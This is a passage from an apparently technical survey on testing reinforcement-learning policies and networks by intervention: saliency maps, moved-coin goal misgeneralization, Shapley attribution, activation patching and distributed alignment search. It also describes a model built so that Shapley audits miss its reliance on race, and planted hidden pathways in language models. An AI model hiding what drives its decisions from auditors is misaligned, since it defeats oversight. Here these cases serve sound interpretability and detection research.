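| How far does forcing this move shift J from its usual behaviour? | KL measure | 0.010 nats for left, 0.637 for right |
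| How much do K's actual choices affect J on average? | Mutual information under K's own policy | 0.073 nats |
| How much would K's moves affect J if K made each equally often? | Mutual information under uniform interventions | 0.193 nats |
| How much could K affect J at most? | Channel capacity (empowerment, if K senses the result) | 0.193 nats |
| How much does K's push matter if we fix J's move? | Controlled direct effect | At the door: 1 with J left, 0 with J right |
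| How much would K's push achieve if J acted as though K had gone right? | Natural direct effect | At the door: 0.2 |
| How much would J's response achieve if K itself went right? | Natural indirect effect | At the fork: 0.6; at the door: 0 |
| How should we divide the total effect between K's push and K's influence on J? | Shapley value | At the door: 0.5 and 0.3 |

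## Changing what a policy observes

A policy responds to the world only through its observations. To find out whether a feature of those observations drives its behaviour, we can change the feature, run the policy again and compare the results. The test needs a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "If the light were red instead of green and nothing else differed, the cart would go much less often." We would reject this claim if the cart still went nine times in ten, whereas almost any behaviour would fit a vague claim like "The cart pays attention to the light."

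Comparing both actions and returns is useful because one can change without the other. Suppose we edit only the camera image, so that it shows the warehouse cart a red light when the real one is green. The cart now goes with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9. Going on green is worth 0.6 on average, so the expected return falls from 0.54 to 0.06, entirely because the policy responded to the image. Now suppose we turn the real light red in front of a different cart, which goes 90% of the time whatever the light's color. Its actions stay the same, but its expected return falls from 0.54 to −1.26, because entering on red carries a 2-point penalty. A lower return after a change to the environment therefore doesn't show that the policy responded to the change. We need to compare actions to tell whether it did, and returns to measure how much the response mattered.

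### Editing pixels and editing the game state

The light is a single feature, but a policy that plays a video game receives thousands of pixels. Researchers often use a *saliency map*, a heat map of the regions that most affect the network's output. Some methods compute how fast the output changes with each pixel's value. Others blur a small region, cover it with grey or paint over an object with the background colour, then measure how much the output changes. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes these methods as interventions on pixels.

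A game keeps an internal state, such as the positions of the enemies, and draws the screen from it. Pixel edits bypass the drawing step, so they can produce screens that the game could never draw, and the network's output for such a screen may mean very little. If we instead move an enemy in the game state, the game redraws the whole screen consistently. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes of intervention by what changes:

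| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

"Fat-hand" is an older term for an intervention that unintentionally changes other relevant things. For example, moving the player closer to one enemy also changes the player's distance from the others. How we classify an edit depends on the claim we are testing. A reflection preserves the concept "there is a gap in the wall" but not "the gap is on the left". Sometimes we want to change the concept itself, as with the red light, and the edit is then a problem only if it also changes something else that matters.

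### Testing what saliency maps seem to show

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers for claims, based on saliency maps, about game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 of the papers. In all 46, researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 claims had further experimental support. For one of these, researchers suspected that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet next to the route, and the agent didn't collect it. Other claims were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

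Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own, using versions of Atari games in which they could set any part of the game state.

The first concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps often light up around a "tunnel" through the bricks, which suggests the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But the tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle left too did not restore the pattern. The original brightness seems to have depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

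The second test used Amidar, in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, so perhaps the agent was using the score to keep track of its route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it for the whole game at a number from 0 to 200
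- starting it at 3,000 and subtracting 1 to 20 at every step

The edits reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, so the score on the screen did affect its behaviour. But the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. For the maps made by masking objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 for the fixed score to 0.274 for the reset score. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation. All but one of the correlations are statistically insignificant according to the paper's main text, but its appendix lists very small p-values for three of the four, so they are better described as weak than absent. Some of the correlation may be an artefact, because the researchers froze the reward and set the saliency to zero whenever the agent died.

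The third test examined whether the agent watches for nearby enemies in order to avoid them, as their apparently higher saliency suggested. Over 1,000 recorded frames, object saliency showed no consistent relation to distance, and moving the enemies nearer or farther had almost no effect on it. In the blur-based maps, saliency rose as enemies came closer during the recording, and its correlations with distance ranged from −0.19 to −0.32 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five correlations remained statistically distinguishable from zero, at −0.13. Something else that varied during play probably produced most of the original correlation.

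Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for establishing explanations. Their evidence comes from two games and one training method. In the Breakout and enemy tests, they measured changes in the map, not in the agent's play. The results therefore count against reading the maps as evidence of aiming or avoidance, but they don't show whether the agent aimed at tunnels or avoided enemies. Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated edits would not work well on agents with memory, since an agent could carry traces of one edit into the next.

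### The moved coin

Other researchers have measured behaviour directly, without the map. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level and scores only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The paper calls this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

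An agent that only runs right will still hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would touch a coin it couldn't see. In a later experiment, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, which would look like partial success without the baseline agent's 55.50% for comparison. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

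Moving the coin showed that the agent was not pursuing it, but not whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" fits its behaviour better. But the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A gradient-based map had highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, but the map alone couldn't have shown that the coin had no effect.

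Training on more varied levels largely fixed the problem. The agents became much better at pursuing the coin when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere. Both results support the view that the agents ran right because the coin's position varied too little in training.

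### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Policies trained to copy an expert can pick up similar shortcuts. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, a rule that predicts the driver's actions well in the recordings. The network fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake. An identical network whose input excludes the dashboard drives well.

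de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the input in two control tasks and three Atari games. For the Atari games, they drew it as a small symbol on the screen. In Pong, the policy with this extra information predicted unseen expert actions better than the policy without it, yet earned less reward when it played. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and co-workers in which access to the car's past positions improved prediction but raised the average number of collisions from 3.38 to 6.49. Accuracy on recorded data therefore can't tell us whether a policy relies on the right inputs.

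Their remedy is to train a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs. During training, they multiply each input variable by a randomly chosen 0 or 1 and give the network this list of zeros and ones, called a mask, as an additional input. With n variables there are 2ⁿ masks, and each gives a policy that relies on a different subset of the inputs. To find which inputs help, they either run the policies with different masks and fit a linear regression to the returns, or ask the expert what to do in the states where the masked policies disagree most.

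Masking works better here than in an ordinary saliency map because the network was trained with missing inputs throughout. However, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues demonstrated the method in simplified environments, where they had deliberately added the misleading input. That paper addresses the narrower case where the misleading input is known to be the previous action, and its method needs no access to the environment during training.

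### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Saliency maps are still common. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 32 works that use them, compared with five on counterfactual states, which are altered inputs that would change the policy's action. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers typically make these maps for a single agent on a few examples and inspect them by eye.

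This can be misleading, as in Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier work showing that trained agents were using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was. Their performance dropped when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. Yet maps of the agents look sensible, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

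Blüml and colleagues extended this kind of test to more than 30 Atari games by overwriting values in the game's memory. Many of their edits make the game easier. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the edit stops all the cars. To check that the edits didn't make the games harder, the researchers recruited non-expert players for 15 games. People improved on 13 of the edited versions, while the deep-learning agents did much worse on most of them. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the agents trained on pixels, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

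The human results rule out greater difficulty as the explanation for most of the games, but they don't rule out unfamiliarity. A screen full of stationary cars is new to the agent, so it might act poorly there even if it hadn't relied on any particular shortcut. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their properties instead of pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still did, so unfamiliar pixels can't be the whole explanation. Finding out which feature an agent relies on requires a narrower edit, such as the one to the Pong opponent.

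Robot policies that take camera images and written instructions have similar weaknesses. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of simulated tasks, including the camera angle, the lighting, the robot's starting position and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes cut success from 95% to below 30% in some cases. Rewording the instruction had little effect, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely. *LangForce* (2026) attributes this to training data in which the task can usually be inferred from the scene alone.

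More recent policies vary in how well they handle changes to the instruction. *APT* (2026) reports 77.6% success under the language changes of LIBERO-Plus, whereas the method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) averages 50.8% over all seven kinds of change and is weak on language. High success under reworded instructions is good evidence that a policy follows them only if the task can't be inferred from the scene alone. A stricter test would keep the scene the same and give an instruction for a different task.

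Not all evaluations of explanation methods include a causal test. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) approximates a network with a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, and measures how often the two choose the same action. It also includes a study in which 30 people were asked to predict the tree's actions. But a simpler policy can agree with the network while following a different rule. On CoinRun's training levels, for example, "go to the coin" and "go right" would recommend nearly the same actions, so either rule would score well as an explanation.

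*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) uses an exact search to find the smallest changes to a state that alter the policy's chosen action. It also finds the connected region of states around the original where the action stays the same. The search queries the policy itself, so each result has been checked against the policy's actual choices. The method is limited to environments with discrete states.

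Some policies write out their reasoning before they act, and that text becomes an input to the decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares decisions made after the full reasoning, after a truncated version and after neutral filler. If filler works just as well, the decision may depend on the presence of text rather than its content.

### Two features that are always equal

The moved-coin test puts the agent in a situation that training never included. Doing this is more controversial when the aim is to divide a network's output among its inputs. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee in a kitchen where a bowl always stands beside the cup, so it may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl. Let x₁ be 1 if the cup is on the left and 0 if it is on the right, and define x₂ the same way for the bowl. The two are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. Suppose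 the network outputs x₁.

At (1, 1) the output is 1, compared with an average of 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide. The Shapley value averages what each feature adds over both orders of including them, but we still have to decide what to do with a feature that we have not yet included. *Interventional* Shapley values draw it from its usual distribution, whatever the other feature is. *Conditional* ones draw it from its distribution given the other feature. The expected outputs are:

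| Features included | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cup only | 1 | 1 |
| Bowl only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the interventional rule, the cup adds 0.5 in either order and the bowl adds nothing, so their shares are 0.5 and 0. With the conditional rule, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same example to argue for the interventional rule. The bowl has no effect on the output, so it should get no credit. They distinguish the real objects from the numbers we feed into the network. The cup and bowl may be linked in the kitchen, but we can set the two numbers independently, and only the numbers cause the output. We therefore don't need to know how the real objects affect each other. In experiments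 on linear models, where the right answer is known, the interventional values had smaller errors.

The objection is that the interventional rule needs the network's output at (1, 0) and (0, 1), neither of which appeared in training. Suppose another network gives the same outputs on (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), but gives −9 on (1, 0). It would behave identically in the kitchen, yet its interventional values at (1, 1) would be −2 for the cup and 2.5 for the bowl. Its conditional values would still be 0.25 each. The linear experiments of Janzing and colleagues couldn't reveal this problem, because a linear model behaves the same way on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones.

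Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that the problem can be serious in practice. They trained a model to detect outliers in which the first 5 of 20 features broke the usual pattern, and counted an explanation as wrong unless those 5 features received the largest shares. Interventional explanations were wrong about a quarter of the time with very little noise and two-thirds of the time with the most noise, while conditional explanations were wrong far less often. Mixing features from different data points had created new outliers, which distorted the interventional explanations.

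Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to depend less on the entry for sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its interventional value for sex was zero. That value is correct for the effect of changing the entry alone, but misleading as a measure of whether the predictions still reflect people's sex, because such a network can infer sex from other entries.

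*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a deliberate deception in which interventional values are harder to defend. A model relies entirely on a sensitive feature such as race for realistic inputs but behaves differently on unrealistic ones, so that the interventional values assign race no credit. At least for realistic inputs, the values therefore fail even at their intended purpose, which is to measure how much the model relies on each feature.

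*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that the conditional rule requires a further model of how the features are related, and concludes that both rules cause serious problems. The 2023 paper proposes a compromise that keeps the interventional approach but excludes unrealistic combinations. For the cup and bowl, this would leave only (1, 1) and (0, 0) and give the conditional answer of 0.25 each. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also credits a feature for its indirect effects through other features, which requires knowing how the features affect one another.

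Attribution for policies also depends on which output we explain. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) gives a grid example in which the best action is the same everywhere, so the agent doesn't need to know its position. The expected return still varies with position, from 8 to 9, and Shapley values for that prediction attribute part of it to the agent's vertical coordinate. The coordinate affects only the expected return, but someone could misread these values as showing that it influences the agent's actions.

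### Choosing a test in practice

Interventional values are suited to testing whether a policy uses an input, and conditional values to measuring how informative the input is about the policy's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that researchers always state which version they computed. If the two versions differ greatly, the features are probably correlated, and it is worth checking how many of the interventional queries were unrealistic.

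If we can run the policy, a direct test is usually easier to interpret than either version. Editing the state is generally better than editing the pixels, because it keeps the observation consistent. If we can only edit pixels, we should try several replacements, such as a blur, the background and a real object from another frame. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to label any picture with many black pixels "dog". Blacking out parts of a picture would then mostly measure the effect of the black pixels. Making a similar-sized edit to something irrelevant, as a control, helps separate the effect of the feature from the effect of disturbing the input at all.

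When two features always occur together in training, like the floor and the pill in the T-shaped maze, we have to create the missing combination. How the policy then behaves matters as much as its score. The CoinRun agents kept running competently to the right, which is good evidence that they had learned to do so in training. If they had jumped about aimlessly, we would have learned only that the new levels disrupted their behavior. If the policy is likely to encounter the new combination in use, its response matters whatever the cause, and adding some examples to the training data may help. We would then have to repeat the test, because the retrained network is a different policy.

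## Changing activations inside a policy network

Editing the camera image can show that the light affects the warehouse cart's action. To find out which part of the network carries the effect, we have to change the network's internal activations. The standard method is *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another.

### Copying an activation from one run to another

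Suppose a cart's network ends in two numbers, called logits, one for going and one for waiting. The larger the logit for going compared with the logit for waiting, the more likely the cart is to go. We then patch in four steps:

1. Run the network on an image with a green light, the "clean" input, and store its activations. The logit difference is 3.0.
2. Run it on the same image with a red light, the "corrupted" input. The logit difference is −1.0.
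3. Run it on the red image again, but replace one activation with its stored value from the green run. Let the network compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Read off the new logit difference, say 2.0.

The *recovered fraction* shows how much of the gap between the two runs the copied activation closes:

recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75

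With red as the reference, the numerator is the natural indirect effect of the light through this activation, and the denominator is the total effect. Natural indirect effects through different activations don't generally add up to the total effect, so their fractions need not sum to 1. The fraction also depends on the scale. In the same three runs, the cart has a 95%, 27% and 88% chance of going, so the recovered fraction is 0.90 on the probability scale.

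We can also copy activations in the other direction, from the red run into the green one. In *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, Nadaf (2026) describes this as a test of whether a component is necessary, and the original direction as a test of whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results when a behaviour is overdetermined. If either of two channels is enough to make the cart go, copying green-run activations into one makes the cart go on red, but copying red-run activations into one doesn't stop it on green.

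Reading each component's contribution from a single run would take less compute than intervening on it. This is possible in a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers during training, because the score is a sum with one term for each component. Nadaf compared these terms with patching effects in two reward models, using about 695 pairs of answers for each. The average rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027, so components with larger terms did not tend to have larger patching effects. Nadaf suggests that other pathways compensate when one component changes.

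### Ablation, steering and distributed alignment search

*Ablation* removes the information in an activation by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated input. Zero is the simplest choice, but some activations are almost never zero in ordinary operation. *Steering* adds a vector to the activations, often the difference between the network's activations in two kinds of situation.

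These methods work best if we know which neurons to change. A feature may instead be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. If we treat the activations of a layer as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron, such a feature may correspond to a direction that doesn't line up with any axis. For a direction v of length 1, we can copy only the part of the activation that lies along v from run A into run B:

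new activation = activation in B + (v · activation in A − v · activation in B) v

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such directions by training. The researcher first states a hypothesis, such as "this layer stores the colour of the light", and uses it to predict the network's output after each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions, with the network's weights frozen, so that the swaps produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of new test swaps that produce the predicted output. Training favours any direction that has the right effect on the output, whether or not the network normally uses it.

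### Cheese in a maze

Langosco and colleagues trained networks to find cheese in mazes, as well as the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. One of the maze networks was trained only on mazes with the cheese in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the part of this network that represents the cheese. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. They inspected the grids and found 11 channels whose positive activations appeared where the cheese was.

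If those channels carry only the position of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from another maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. The researchers tested this in 200 mazes, at the square where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the top-right corner. The most probable action changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the policy's choice partly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry something else.

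A control experiment with 11 randomly chosen channels supports the same reading. This time the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing those channels had 70% as much effect as with the cheese in a random place. Mini and colleagues say these results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate.

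They also tried to redirect the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but it was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the top right. They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 for editing all 11 channels. The score is not a success rate, since an agent that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would follow a ten-step path without error only about 1.3% of the time.

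Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

### Plans in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether an agent had learned to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle game. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent plays well without a built-in model of the game. Its network has three layers with memory, which run three times before each move.

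They began with *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a given piece of information from the activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did much better with the agent's activations as input than with the raw board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the predictions improved with each extra round of computation, as they would if the agent were refining a plan.

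A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent acts on it. Bush and colleagues therefore used the probes to steer the agent. Each probe contains a vector for each class it can predict, such as "up" or "never", and adding that vector to the network's activations at a square should make the network represent that class there. They designed levels where the agent normally took a short route instead of a long one. They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector to point the agent, or a box, along the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

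| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes worked better than random ones in every layer, which is good evidence that the content of the vectors mattered. But a random vector sent the agent the long way about 30% of the time, so some of the effect may have come from simply disturbing the network. With random vectors, the results for the agent's route also varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five probes. The 200 levels of each type were reflections and rotations of 25 designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate designs would.

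In the published examples, the probes decoded the long route after an edit, before the agent had finished following it. This further suggests that the edit changed the agent's plan as well as its next move.

### The right answer through the wrong pathway

An edit can produce the predicted action through a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs. Suppose one layer of the cart's network contains two numbers. The first is 1 for a green light and −1 for a red one, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for both colours, but later layers would make the cart go if it were 1.

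Copying the whole layer from the green run into the red run replaces (−1, 0) with (1, 0). This has no effect on the action, because later layers don't use the first number, the only one that changed. Now suppose we copy only along the diagonal direction, v = (1, 1)/√2. The two runs differ by √2 along v, so the formula adds (1, 1) to the red activation and gives (0, 1), which makes the cart go. The edit has only used the difference in the first number to switch on the second, but the result could be mistaken for evidence that we have found where the layer stores the colour that the cart acts on.

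Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. The direction combines a *disconnected* part, which differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, with a *dormant* part, which could affect the output but doesn't normally vary. They report finding such directions in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In one task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to answer "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, but it was in a block of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute very little to the task. They also used DAS to find a direction elsewhere in GPT-2 that they consider genuine, after checking its role with further experiments.

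In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as real features of how the network represents information. They also object to the test, which repeats the edit using only the part of the direction that the next layer can read and counts the direction as illusory if much of the effect disappears.

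Their counterexample is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, so both sides regard it as a genuine direction. Changing that unit from its value for x = 1 to its value for x = 5 raises the output from 1 to 5. Using only the readable part of the direction raises it only to 1.8 from 1, so the test would reject the direction.

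This figure depends on leaving the readable part at less than unit length. Wu and colleagues say that the original code rescales it, and they expect this to make the problem worse, but in their example rescaling brings the output back to 5. Rescaling gives the same output for the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, so the rescaled test can't distinguish the two directions either.

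The two groups also disagree about how strong the effect in GPT-2 was. Swaps in the suspect neurons produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much the swap reduced the logit difference between the names. The two measures can differ sharply, because an edit that reduces a logit difference from 3.0 to 0.5 removes 83% of it but leaves the same name with the higher logit.

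Unnatural activations are common even without a search for directions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a simple geometric argument. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r). Both values occur naturally, but the resulting point is outside the circle, 1.41r from its centre. They also found unnatural activations in practice with three common methods, including DAS.

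They call such a departure harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or causes changes in behaviour that the experiment doesn't detect. Which departures count as harmless depends on what we want to claim. If we only want to steer the agent, it may not matter which pathway produces the behaviour, but it matters a great deal if we want to explain what the agent does without intervention.

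### Planting hidden pathways

It is hard to test a method for detecting edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism, because in an ordinary network nobody knows which edits those are. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). Each pathway switches on only above a threshold that none of the benchmark prompts reaches, so adding the pathways doesn't change the models' answers to those prompts. If an edit gives the predicted answer, the researchers can repeat it with the pathways switched off. If the answer then flips, the edit succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

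The experiments comprised about 1.4 million interventions. The two main tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" and choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun. The pathways took four forms: new neurons that are normally silent, extra input to one existing neuron, extra input spread over 64 neurons, and extra input spread over 128 neurons. In the last form, each neuron stays within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

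Liu and Chen tested whether suspicious edits can be detected by measuring how far the edited activation is from the nearest natural one. They scored this by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the gender task and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. A score below 0.5 means that the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, whereas changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

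Their own detector is based on the edit's effects in later layers. They first record the range of each later neuron in natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the edit while clamping those neurons to their recorded ranges, and divide the resulting drop in logit difference by the typical difference on natural prompts. For example, if clamping reduces the difference from 3.0 to 0.5 and the typical difference is 2.5, the score is 1. An edit that has no effect on later layers scores 0, even if it looks very unnatural.

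The clamping test reached an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 in every model for the three forms of pathway that push individual neurons out of range. This is close to a best case, because the test is designed to detect out-of-range activity. For the silent neurons, clamping is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how the researchers defined the right answer. When every neuron stayed within its range, the AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activations closer to natural combinations before clamping raised it to 0.73–0.85 in most of those cases, but it remained at 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B on the gender task.

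DAS was especially likely to find the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the gender task with one of the three detectable forms present, 81% to 100% of its successes worked mostly through the pathways. The share was often much lower on the "is" or "are" task, where it was at most 7% in GPT-2. A high interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network normally uses the direction DAS found. In GPT-2, penalising DAS for producing unnatural activity in later layers cut the share on the gender task from nearly 100% to under 5%, while its success rate fell from between 94% and 98% to between 87% and 89%.

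Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the original models, without planted pathways. For standard patching, steering and DAS, at most 0.8% of successful edits scored above 1. They then made DAS avoid the direction it had already found and the main direction in which the activations vary. In Pythia-6.9B, this restricted search still found 2,232 successful edits, and none scored above 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successful edits on the "is" or "are" task scored above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the gender task.

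The Qwen edits may have worked through the wrong mechanism, but this cannot be confirmed because nobody knows the correct mechanism in an unmodified model, and later layers may also react to the clamping itself. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are evidence only against wrong-mechanism successes that push neurons out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of those successes, but at most 2.6% of wrong-mechanism successes in which every neuron stayed within its range.

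### Checking an edit to another kind of policy

All of this evidence comes from language models choosing between two words, so we can't use the rates to estimate how often edits to a maze or Sokoban network work through the wrong pathway. But the same problem can arise in any network where a layer ignores some directions in its input. Nearest-neighbour distance did badly in models where the right answer was known, so it is also a poor basis for trusting an edit to another policy.

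The clamping test could be adapted to the maze network. We would record the range of each later activation in ordinary runs where the policy chose the same action, then repeat the +5.5 edit with those activations clamped to their recorded ranges. If the agent no longer headed for the target, the edit had probably relied on activations outside those ranges. The ranges may depend on which ordinary runs we use, since mazes with the cheese only at the top right may give narrower ones than mazes with cheese everywhere. In the Sokoban agent, the effects of an edit also persist in memory, so we would have to keep clamping on later moves.

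We can also compare an internal edit with the corresponding change to the world. Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference between the maze network's activations with and without cheese, which made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese across 100 mazes. In some mazes but not others, the agent then behaved just as it did when they removed the real cheese. Adding the same difference had no effect on how often the agent went for the cheese, so the difference can't simply control how strongly the agent pursues it.

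## Measuring one agent's influence on another

When several policies share an environment, each agent's actions affect what the others do. We can measure this influence by changing one agent's action and observing how another agent's behaviour changes, much as we changed pixels or activations to study a single network. The second agent's behaviour also depends on its own observations, memory and random draws, which we may not be able to see.

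Researchers have mostly developed these measures as training rewards, hoping that agents rewarded for influencing each other would learn to coordinate. If the agents then score higher in a game, the reward was useful, but the influence estimates behind it may still be inaccurate.

### Comparing J's responses to K's possible actions

Jaques and colleagues measure agent K's influence on agent J at one time step as follows:

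1. List the actions that K could have taken.
2. For each action, run J's policy network as if K had taken it, with all other inputs unchanged, and store J's action probabilities.
3. Average these distributions, weighting each by how likely K is to take the action.
4. Calculate the KL divergence of J's distribution after K's real action from the average.

influence = D( P(J's action | a, o, m) ‖ Σ P(a′ | o, m) P(J's action | a′, o, m) )

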